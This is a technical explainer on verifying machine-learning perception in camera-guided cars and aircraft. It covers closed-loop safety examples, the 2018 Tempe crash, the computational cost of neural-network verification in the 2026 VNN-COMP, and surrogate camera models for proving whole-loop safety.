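# White-box analysis and black-box synthesis for verifying machine-learning perception in closed-loop systems

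## The closed loop, the perception module and two ways of examining it

Cars, aircraft and robots increasingly use cameras to steer. In these machines, the perception module is a neural network, a program that engineers train on examples instead of writing out as rules. It turns each image into a few numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead, and a controller turns those numbers into a command to the brakes or the steering. Verifying such a machine means showing that the whole system stays out of danger. Verification draws on control engineering, machine learning and formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines mathematically.

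Perception is the hard part of the system to verify. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, that a network can have billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and that nobody has a formal specification of what it should output for a given image. Test drives and simulation work on complete vehicles, but they give no guarantee about situations that nobody tested.

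### One step of the loop

The state of the system is the short list of quantities that describe where the vehicle is and how it moves. The camera produces an image that depends on the state and also on lighting, weather and whatever else is in view. The perception module turns the image into an estimate of the state, the controller picks an action from the estimate, and the action changes the state, from which the camera takes its next image. This cycle is the closed loop. With t counting the steps, it reads:

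- Camera: oₜ = h(sₜ, ξₜ)
- Perception module: ŝₜ = P(oₜ)
- Controller: uₜ = C(ŝₜ)
- Dynamics: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

Here s is the state, ξ is the lighting and other surroundings, o is the image, ŝ is the estimate and u is the action. One step of the loop is sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, C(P(h(sₜ, ξₜ)))). The ground truth is the actual value of what the module estimates, and the perception error is the difference between ŝₜ and the ground truth. An error changes the action, which changes the next state and therefore the next image. The images that reach the module thus depend in part on its earlier errors, and a fixed set of test images cannot reproduce this dependence.

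Two examples recur throughout the research. In emergency braking, a car drives towards a stationary obstacle, and the state consists of the distance d and the speed v. In the version that Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, analyse, the perception module estimates the distance from an image of 32 by 32 pixels. The controller combines this estimate with the true speed and sets a braking command u between 0 and 1, twenty times a second. The dynamics take two lines, with δ = 0.05 seconds:

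- dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − vₜδ
- vₜ₊₁ = vₜ − (2.53 + 5.40uₜ)δ

The car thus loses 2.53 m/s every second with the brake released and 7.93 m/s with the brake fully on.

The aircraft example comes from Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. A Cessna 208B taxis down a runway at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. Its state is the sideways offset p from the centreline and the heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway. The network estimates both, and the steering angle φ is a weighted sum of the two estimates that turns the aircraft back towards the centre. Since the wheels are 5 m apart from front to back, the dynamics reduce to:

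- pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + 5δ sin θₜ
- θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + δ tan φₜ

The difficult parts of these four equations are h and P, and researchers have often shrunk both to make them easier to handle. The rest is familiar to control engineers. For example, Katz and colleagues reduced the taxiing images from colour frames of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale ones of 8 by 16, as described in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024).

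### What counts as safe

Under a safety requirement, the system must never enter an unsafe state. If Aₜ is the set of unsafe states at step t, then sₜ must lie outside Aₜ for every t from 0 to some last step T. For the aircraft, a state is unsafe when |p| exceeds 10 m, the edge of the runway. Katz and colleagues also want the controller to guide the aircraft towards the centre of the runway. For the car, a state is unsafe when d reaches zero. Akinwande and colleagues also require the car to stop within the period they analyse.

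Mitra and colleagues use a lane-keeping car to explain why the safety requirement doesn't mention pixels. Defining lane markings by pixel colour is impractical, but it is easy to state how far the car may drift from the middle of the lane. A wrong estimate therefore violates the requirement only if the controller's response to it, carried through the dynamics, brings the vehicle into an unsafe state.

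### Why accuracy does not settle safety

Developers usually rate a perception module by its accuracy on labelled images. An invented example shows what this rating leaves out. A car approaches an obstacle at 10 m/s. Its camera takes ten frames a second, or one per metre at this speed, starting 40 m from the obstacle. In each frame, the controller brakes at 5 m/s² if the module places the obstacle 15 m away or nearer, and lets the car roll if the module misses it. With perfect perception, the car brakes for 10 m and stops 5 m short of the obstacle. Now suppose the module misses the obstacle in exactly 10 of the first 40 frames.

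| Where the misses fall | Share of first 40 frames missed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| In a row, from 35 m to 26 m | 25% | Car stops 5 m short |
| Every fourth frame, until the car stops | 25% | Car stops about 1.9 m short |
| In a row, from 15 m onwards | 25% | Car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s |

Misses far from the obstacle have no effect, because the car would not have braked there anyway. With a scattered miss, the car loses a tenth of a second of braking before it detects the obstacle in the next frame. During the unbroken run of misses close to the obstacle, the car travels ten metres without braking. Stopping in the remaining five metres would require a deceleration of 10 m/s², twice what this car can achieve.

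Simulations with a real driving program show the same pattern. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) bypassed the perception part of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and gave its decision-making part the true positions of other road users, with some deleted at random for varying lengths of time. When the car followed another vehicle towards a red light, the share of runs without a collision rose with the frequency of detection only up to about 75%, and then levelled off. The length of the gaps mattered far more. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated highway driving in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds at a time, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. These percentages are specific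 to the controllers and artificial error patterns tested, but the length of the gaps matters for other cars too, because a longer gap leaves less distance for braking.

The direction of an error also matters. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups missed objects with objects that the module places too far away, because both errors make a dangerous situation look safe, but a false alarm causes unwanted braking. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines patterns of misperception over a whole drive. One such pattern covers all drives in which at least 30% of frames contain a missed object within 20 m. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores a missed object by the peak deceleration it later makes necessary, and a false alarm by the speed lost in braking for it.

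### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the perception module output and how the rest of the system responded.

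| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Static and neighbouring lane, alternating | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane | None |
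| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Warning sound, gradual slowdown |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, so it did well on object detection alone. But the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed, and without that history it could not work out that she was moving across the road. The design also did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The controller needed an estimate of her path, and that estimate was wrong until 1.2 seconds before impact.

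Uber's engineers feared false alarms, so they had programmed the car's controller to wait one second before braking whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s². If braking within that limit still couldn't prevent the collision after that second, the car would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. At 43 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 27 m to stop, and roughly 22 m remained. The design relied on the operator to step in, but she had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

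The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Perception was therefore only part of the failure at Tempe. The Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, might have prevented the crash. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard car of the same model also either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

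Piazzoni and colleagues recreated this kind of failure in their simulator by having the module detect a jaywalking pedestrian perfectly in every frame but lose track of the person's identity at random. As the chance of a loss approached one half, the driving program could no longer estimate the pedestrian's velocity and did not brake. Frequent brief losses were the dangerous ones here, the reverse of the car-following result. Which errors are harmful depends on what the controller computes from the estimates, so nobody can identify them by studying the perception module alone.

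### Inside the network or from outside

White-box analysis uses a network's weights and structure, usually to prove that a property holds for every input in a set. An analyst might prove, for example, that brightening or darkening any pixel of a certain runway image by up to 2% never shifts the estimated offset by more than half a metre. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. The analyst runs the module, records its estimates and compares them with the ground truth.

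Black-box synthesis also constructs a simpler object from the recorded behaviour (a model, a contract, an error bound or a controller), which the analysis then uses. Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019) take this approach in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* because they consider full perception modules too complex to design a controller around. However, how much computation white-box analysis requires depends on the network and the property.

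White-box analysis has a limit that more computation would not remove. The network's weights determine which estimate follows from an image, but they do not contain the true distance at which the camera took it. Mitra and colleagues stress that tools for analysing networks therefore cannot by themselves check a relation between the true state and the estimate. The analyst also needs some account of which images can occur in each state.

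### Proof and search

Verification, in the strict sense, proves that no run of a stated model of the system violates the safety requirement. Falsification searches for a run that does, called a counterexample, and one may still exist if the search finds none. A single counterexample is enough to show that the system as modelled is unsafe.

Proofs about closed loops usually work with reachable sets, the sets of all states the system can reach from given starting states. Analysts can rarely compute these sets exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and possibly others. If the over-approximation of the car's distance from the obstacle at some step runs from 0.4 m to 3 m, every real run keeps clear of the obstacle at that step. If it runs from −0.2 m to 3 m, the car may be unsafe, or the over-approximation may just be too loose. Akinwande and colleagues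 therefore sort starting states into verified, falsified and unresolved, and an unresolved region is not evidence of either safety or danger.

Papers do not always use these terms this way. The component that Ghosh and colleagues call a verifier is a falsification tool, and their procedure reports success if it finds no counterexample within a fixed number of attempts, which is useful evidence but not a proof.

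### Two things called a surrogate

Geng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that no equation maps a vehicle's position to the pixels of a photograph. Researchers who want to analyse the loop must replace the camera with something else, and they use the word "surrogate" for two quite different replacements.

A surrogate camera maps a state to the images that the camera could produce in that state. Given a distance of 20 m, it might generate the scene under every height of the sun, and the real perception network then processes those images. Akinwande and colleagues, Katz and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues use surrogates of this type, although Akinwande and colleagues call theirs a "perception surrogate". A surrogate perception model replaces both the camera and the network. Given the same 20 m, it returns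 a set of estimates, such as all distances from 17 m to 24 m, so the analysis involves no images. Ghosh and colleagues use "surrogate" in this sense. The perception contract in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also maps each state to a set of estimates, with the added condition that the loop stays safe when the map replaces perception.

The choice determines which assumptions a safety result depends on. With a surrogate camera, verification still takes more computation as the real network grows, and the result holds on the road only if the generated images cover those the real camera will take. With a surrogate perception model, the network's size no longer matters, but someone has to show that the real estimates fall inside the set. In the example above, a single estimate of 30 m at a true distance of 20 m would invalidate the argument.

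### The order of work

An engineer making or judging a safety argument would do well to consider first how hard the network's weights are to analyse, because that determines whether a proof about the real network is feasible. If it is, the engineer can then combine the network with a surrogate camera and try to prove the whole loop safe. For a network of any size, the engineer can search for failures in simulation and use the counterexamples to build a surrogate perception model and a controller that tolerates its errors. Another option is to derive a perception contract from the safety requirement, limiting the estimation error allowed in each state, and then use labelled data to bound how often the real module exceeds those limits. Most of these results hold for a simulator or a dataset, so they need checking against real cameras and weather before anyone chooses a method and assembles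 a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

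## What it costs to analyse a perception network's weights

A computer can finish some proofs about a perception module in a second, but others exceed any reasonable time limit. The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how long a proof will take.

### A verification query

White-box tools answer one kind of question, called a verification query. It consists of a set X of inputs, a network f and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and it holds if f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For the braking car, X might contain every image that differs by at most 2% in any pixel from one photograph taken 20 m from the obstacle, and Y might contain all distances from 18 m to 22 m. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest, so Y contains the outputs in which the correct class has the highest score.

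Testing cannot prove that the property in such a query holds, because X contains too many images to check one by one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each value may stay the same or move one step up or down, X already contains 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits. Verification tools therefore analyse whole sets of images at once. A tool returns a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer. A sound tool never reports a proof of a false property, and a complete tool settles every query given enough time.

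### Bounds and splits by hand

Many networks consist of layers of weighted sums, each followed by the function ReLU(z), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two such neurons is small enough to verify by hand:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x in [−1, 1]

One of the two terms is always zero and the other equals the size of x, so y ranges over [0, 1]. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

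- x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x.
- ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], and so does ReLU(−x).
- Their sum y lies in [0, 2].

This result is an over-approximation. The output could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once, but the intervals do not record that both neurons receive the same x. A tool that had to prove y ≤ 1.5 would fail, although the property is true. Branch and bound repairs this by splitting the input set and bounding each part again:

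- For x in [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1].
- For x in [0, 1], ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1].

One split recovers the exact range, but better bounds can sometimes make the split unnecessary. Linear bound propagation encloses each neuron's output between straight lines instead of two constants. Over [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ 1.

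Bounding each neuron with straight lines does not always give an exact result. The network y = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5) peaks at 0.5. To bound it from above, a tool needs a line above ReLU(x), again (x + 1)/2, and a line below ReLU(x − 0.5), which can be a(x − 0.5) for any slope a between 0 and 1. The best slope, 1/4, gives only y ≤ 0.75. Splitting at x = 0 helps here too. To the left, both neurons output 0. To the right, ReLU(x) is x, and a slope of 1/2 gives the exact bound, y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

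Current tools do the same on networks with millions of neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best performers combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors (GPUs). The winner, α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, adjusts the slopes automatically to tighten the bounds. Other tools use zonotopes, sets described by a centre and a list of directions in which several values vary together. Keeping fewer directions makes the computation faster but the bounds looser (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021).

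### How the number of cases grows

A neuron is undecided when the bounds on its input allow both positive and negative values, so ReLU could either pass the value on or return 0. Once a tool has fixed the choice for every undecided neuron, the network is a linear function on that part of the input set, and standard optimisation software can check it exactly. With k undecided neurons, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations to check. Ten neurons give up to 1,024 combinations, and fifty give up to about 10¹⁵, which would take about 36 years to check at a million per second.

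A verifier can usually rule out most combinations early. In the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two undecided neurons give four on/off combinations to consider, but any nonzero input switches on exactly one neuron. A tight enough bound also settles a case while other neurons are still undecided, as in the network that peaks at 0.5.

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Every known algorithm for an NP-complete problem can take exponential time in the worst case, and a fast algorithm for one such problem would lead to fast algorithms for all of them.

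This is because a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which each variable must be set to true (1) or false (0) so that every clause, such as "a or b or not c", is true. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if that clause is false and 0 if it is true. For an input x between 0 and 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1, so it detects inputs that are not truth values. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes all these terms zero.

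Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used an encoding of this kind to build 100 competition queries with up to 100 variables each. Four tools settled all 100. Because the problem is NP-complete, no algorithm can settle every query in polynomial time unless P = NP, but this worst-case limit does not determine how long a particular query will take.

### The 2026 competition

The competition is the best evidence of how much computing it takes to analyse a perception network's weights. Its organisers ran 13 tools on machines that cost the same to rent, and presented the results in July 2026. The main track had 3,373 queries, with time limits from 20 seconds to about 20 minutes. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. But almost a third of the queries concerned sentences encoded as just 30 numbers, so the image benchmarks give a better idea of what a perception engineer can expect.

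| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values that vary | Proved | Refuted | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 200 |
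| Cut-down YOLO detector | – | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 72 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |

*Results for α,β-CROWN, from Ladner and colleagues.*

VGG-16, which classifies photographs, was the largest network but among the easiest to analyse. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of its 18 properties in 9 to 26 seconds each. The other three took about 18 minutes each.

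The competition version of YOLO, a family of object detectors, replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved is that at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence after any small change to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 images. The property does not cover distance, which a braking controller needs.

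MetaRoom is closer to a robot's situation, because its input sets describe movements of the camera. The movements are tiny, such as 0.00001 m forwards or backwards or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. At a radius of 0.00001 m, it would take 50,000 queries to cover one metre of a car's approach to an obstacle under a single lighting condition. The benchmark's designers chose these radii, so they are not the limit of what the tools can do, but even a score of 99 out of 100 at such radii can fall far short of a useful guarantee.

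Transformers were harder to verify for their size. They use attention, which computes how strongly each part of an image should influence the others. The competition's two vision transformers have two or three layers, and tools had to prove that the predicted class stays the same when each colour value shifts by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. α,β-CROWN proved this in 123 of 200 cases, within 100 seconds each. The benchmark's designers had already removed images that simple bounds could handle, so the share proved over all images would be higher.

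ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, each in under two seconds. That result needs confirmation. The designers of the queries had removed images on which an attack succeeded, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also lost points on ten queries elsewhere for wrong or unsupported answers.

Verification tools can run out of time even on networks designed for verification. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers to make proofs easier, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each, which took about 35 days of machine time in total. For one of the wider networks, 14% of queries timed out.

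### What makes a query hard

The input set often affects the difficulty of analysis more than the network does. Another competition benchmark joins an image generator to a network that estimates distance, with up to 68 million parameters in total. Only five input values vary, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 queries. With so few inputs, a tool can divide the input set into small pieces, as in the hand calculation. It cannot do this for thousands of pixel values, since halving the range of each of 3,072 values would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

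The shape of the set matters too. MetaRoom describes a camera movement by the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during it. Because these are interval bounds, the set includes combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce, and a tool has to prove the property for those as well.

For a given input set, verification takes more computation when more neurons are undecided. A change to one pixel probably leaves most of VGG-16's neurons decided, which would explain its quick proofs. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University demonstrated the effect directly with a program called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network to have more undecided neurons while still computing the same function. The same property is then harder to verify.

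Attention causes a different problem because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the image. A ReLU neuron becomes exactly linear after one split, but a product of two varying quantities stays curved however often the tool splits it. For example, x(1 − x) has a maximum of 0.25 on [0, 1], but interval bounds give 1. Splitting the range into two equal parts lowers the bound to 0.5, and four parts lower it to 0.375. For any even n, splitting into n equal parts gives a bound of 0.25 + 0.5/n, which approaches the true maximum but never reaches it.

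Binary networks, which round their weights or internal values to +1 or −1 to save memory, were harder still. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, most within a few seconds, because a counterexample requires only one image that violates the property. Similarly, four tools refuted all six properties in an aerospace benchmark with 1.2 million input values.

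The way engineers train a network also affects how much computation the analysis takes. Certified training includes the network's computed bounds in the training objective, which favours weights that keep those bounds tight. Two networks with the same layout and number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to verify.

### Wrong answers and rounding errors

The reliability of a proof depends on the program that produced it. The competition counted a reported proof as correct unless another tool supplied a valid counterexample. SobolBox, a tool from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, relies on this rule. It samples the network's outputs, searches around the extremes and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer openly describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. The organisers still counted 204 of them as correct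 and penalised only two.

Two benchmarks, Manino's logic puzzles and SoundnessBench, provide a stricter test because their designers know the answers. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples placed where the usual search methods tend to miss them. α,β-CROWN settled 59 of its 60 queries correctly and received its only penalty of the main track on the remaining one. NeuralSAT had 94 penalties overall, nnenum had 58, and Agate, an early prototype with a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, had 955. These totals include penalties for missing and invalid counterexamples as well as for false proofs. Vibecheck and PyRAT, which came second and third, had no penalties.

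Vibecheck settled 3,108 queries, 56 fewer than the winner. Its developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write it over two months. If developers can now build strong verifiers this quickly, a safety team can run several independent ones on the same query and investigate any disagreement.

Different tools can agree on a wrong result if they share the same error, and rounding is a likely source of shared errors. Many verification algorithms treat arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs on the test machine and in the car.

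Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that missed the required conditions by a small margin. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a property while another refuted a slightly relaxed version of it, and both would be counted correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of standard software. A counterexample that misses the output condition by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer overturns another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that the result in borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

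A proof that guarantees the behaviour of the deployed program has to account for rounding. PyRAT can do this when it runs on an ordinary processor. Another approach is to verify the program code instead of the idealised network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test programs with known answers for tools that take this approach. In the longer term, the competition's organisers want every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

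### No formula for a pedestrian

Even with a tool that answered every query instantly and without error, an engineer would still have to write the query. For a braking car, the natural property to check is that the network reports a pedestrian whenever the image contains one. X would then have to be the set of all images with a pedestrian in them. Nobody can define that set in terms of pixel values, because pedestrians can wear any colour, appear at any size and be half hidden behind parked cars. A formula that correctly identified all such images would itself be a pedestrian detector and would make the network unnecessary.

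Researchers therefore verify something they can write down. Local robustness means that the network's output stays the same, or nearly the same, for all images within a small distance ε of a chosen image:

If every pixel of x differs from x₀ by at most ε, then f(x) gives the same class as f(x₀).

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) traces interest in this property to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who showed that imperceptible changes to an image can mislead even very accurate networks. A person labels what x₀ shows, and the proof extends that label to nearby images.

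Local robustness does not imply that the closed loop is safe. A network that outputs "40 m" for every image is perfectly robust, but a car that relies on it will never brake. Requiring the correct answer at each x₀ excludes this network, but the guarantee still covers only images very close to each x₀. A passing shadow changes many pixels by far more than 1/255. A camera running at 20 frames a second produces 10,000 images, the size of a typical test set, in just over eight minutes, and hardly any of them will lie within 1/255 of a test image.

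A closed loop can also be safe even if its perception network is not locally robust. If a slight change in brightness moves the distance estimate from 30 m to 34 m, a tight robustness property fails, but a car that brakes only at 15 m behaves the same. Likewise, a classifier may switch between "van" and "truck" without affecting a controller that brakes for both.

Robustness checks can still contribute to safety. Mitra and colleagues describe an aircraft-taxiing study that used analyses of the network as runtime guards to filter out images on which the network was likely to misbehave. Robustness also matters if someone might deliberately tamper with the image, because an attacker will look for the small changes that the property rules out. But neither use shows that the estimate is close enough to the truth in every state the vehicle can reach.

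### How far better tools go

Researchers in network verification can fairly reply that both obstacles are shrinking. Verifying small networks has become much faster. The standard benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. In the original experiments, some queries took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. Progress continues on harder problems too. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a report from the α,β-CROWN team that a new technique more than halved the running time for one family of control problems.

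Better training also helps, but it involves a trade-off, which can be seen in Kaulen's classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy here means the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a proof of robustness.

| Network and allowed change per pixel | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
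| Wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The network trained for the larger change misclassifies more than four images in ten, too many for any vehicle to use it. At 2/255, the wider network was more accurate but had a lower certified accuracy. It may not be less robust, because the tools ran out of time before settling some queries. If all of those held, it would reach 74.6%, against 72.6% for the narrower network. The textbook describes theoretical results showing that networks suited to interval bounds can approximate the functions engineers want, but the known construction probably grows exponentially with the size of the input domain.

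Verification has also moved from classifiers to networks that locate things, whose outputs are closer to what a controller needs. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) verifies a network that finds 23 keypoints, such as points on the wings and tail, in photographs of a parked aircraft. Other software calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from these keypoints. The network has about 657,000 parameters and takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, scaled down from 1920 by 1200.

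Luo and Liu started from the error that the whole task can tolerate and derived how far the keypoints may move together. Earlier methods checked each keypoint separately and rejected many harmless combinations of small errors. Each input set contained a photograph, copies of it with a person or vehicle pasted in, and all blends of these images, which is more realistic than uniform pixel noise. The results below are for one pasted object that did not overlap the aircraft.

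| Allowed error in orientation and position | Passed tests on 100 samples | Proved, keypoints together | Proved, keypoints separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°, 4 m sideways and vertically, 20 m in depth | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| 5°, 2 m, 10 m | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 2°, 0.8 m, 4 m | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| 1°, 0.4 m, 2 m | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

These queries averaged about ten seconds each. The joint check is a large advance over the separate one, and it replaces the requirement that the class stay the same with a tolerance that an engineer can relate to the task. But the success rate falls sharply as the tolerance approaches the precision that a vehicle might need near an obstacle. Luo and Liu attribute the gap between test and proof results to loose over-approximation. Objects that covered part of the aircraft also made proofs harder. With four such objects in the set, the method proved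 51.6% of cases even at the widest tolerance, although every case passed the tests.

The blends also limit what these proofs cover. Blending a photograph of a person on the left with one of the same person on the right produces two faint people rather than one person in the middle. The input set therefore includes many images that no camera would take and omits most positions of a person walking past.

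Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, the developers of NeuralSAT, are also working with their colleague Thanh Le on ZonoGPT (2026), a way of representing sets of values to verify large GPT models, the transformers behind many chatbots. If it succeeds, white-box analysis would be able to handle bigger networks, but vision engineers would still need a property to prove.

Progress on specifications has been slower. Since 2026 the competition's standard query language has allowed properties that involve several networks, or several runs of the same one. An engineer could require a compressed network to give nearly the same distance as the original for every image in a set. The engineer then does not have to describe a pedestrian, but the check will miss any mistake that both networks make.

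In the benchmark with the image generator, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a car at that distance. The property requires the network's estimate to match the supplied distance. A property defined only on pixels cannot relate the estimate to the true distance. Of 21 such queries, α,β-CROWN proved eight and refuted twelve. Similarly, placing a surrogate camera in front of the network allows queries about the whole closed loop. However, a counterexample may come from an image that the generator drew badly rather than from a fault in the distance estimate.

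## Proving the whole loop safe with a model of the camera

A closed-loop proof tracks sets of states from one step to the next. If a car is between 20 m and 20.6 m from an obstacle, the proof has to cover every image the camera might take in that range and every braking command the controller might give in response. The perception network's weights do not determine those images, so the analyst needs a model of the camera.

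### Joining the camera to the network

A surrogate camera is a function g(s, z) that returns an image. Its inputs are the state s and a short list of numbers z, the latent variables, which account for everything else that changes the picture. With g in place of the real camera, one step of the loop is:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, C(P(g(sₜ, zₜ))))

If g is also a neural network, an engineer can feed its output into the perception network P and treat the two as a single network. The taxiing network that Katz and colleagues analysed has 128 inputs, one for each pixel of an 8 by 16 image. The joined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's offset, its heading error and two latent variables.

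With so few inputs, dividing the input set becomes practical. Katz and colleagues divided the offset and the heading error into 128 ranges each, which gives 16,384 rectangular cells, and did not divide the latent variables. The property also becomes easy to state, because the images g(20, z) of an obstacle 20 m away, for all z in a given range, form an exactly defined set.

The same construction works for vehicles that move continuously between controller updates. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) combines it with a piecewise linear approximation of the neural controller, so that existing methods for continuous motion apply.

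### From a cell of starting states to a verdict

Akinwande and colleagues combine most of the known techniques into one procedure and run it on each cell in turn. For the braking car, each cell is 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, and 10,000 cells cover distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s.

The procedure first tries to falsify the cell, because that takes little compute. It simulates 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latent variables, then uses higher-precision arithmetic to recompute any run that hits the obstacle. One confirmed collision falsifies the whole cell. Some states in that cell may be safe, but excluding them from the verified region is the cautious choice.

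If the search finds no collision, forward analysis computes bounds on the images that g can produce anywhere in the cell, then on the resulting estimates and braking commands, and then on the next distance and speed. These last bounds form a box that contains every possible next state, and the analysis repeats from that box. The cell is verified once the highest possible speed falls to zero while the lowest possible distance is still positive. If the lowest possible distance reaches zero first, the attempt fails.

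When the procedure fails to verify a cell, it refines the cell by splitting it into smaller ones, all of which it must then verify. It usually stops at 36 pieces, but it cut three cells into 144 each. Geng and colleagues distinguish two reasons a cell might need splitting. A mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe starting states, so no proof can cover all of it, and the best place to split it is along the boundary between them. A loose cell is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, but the computed bounds are too wide to show it.

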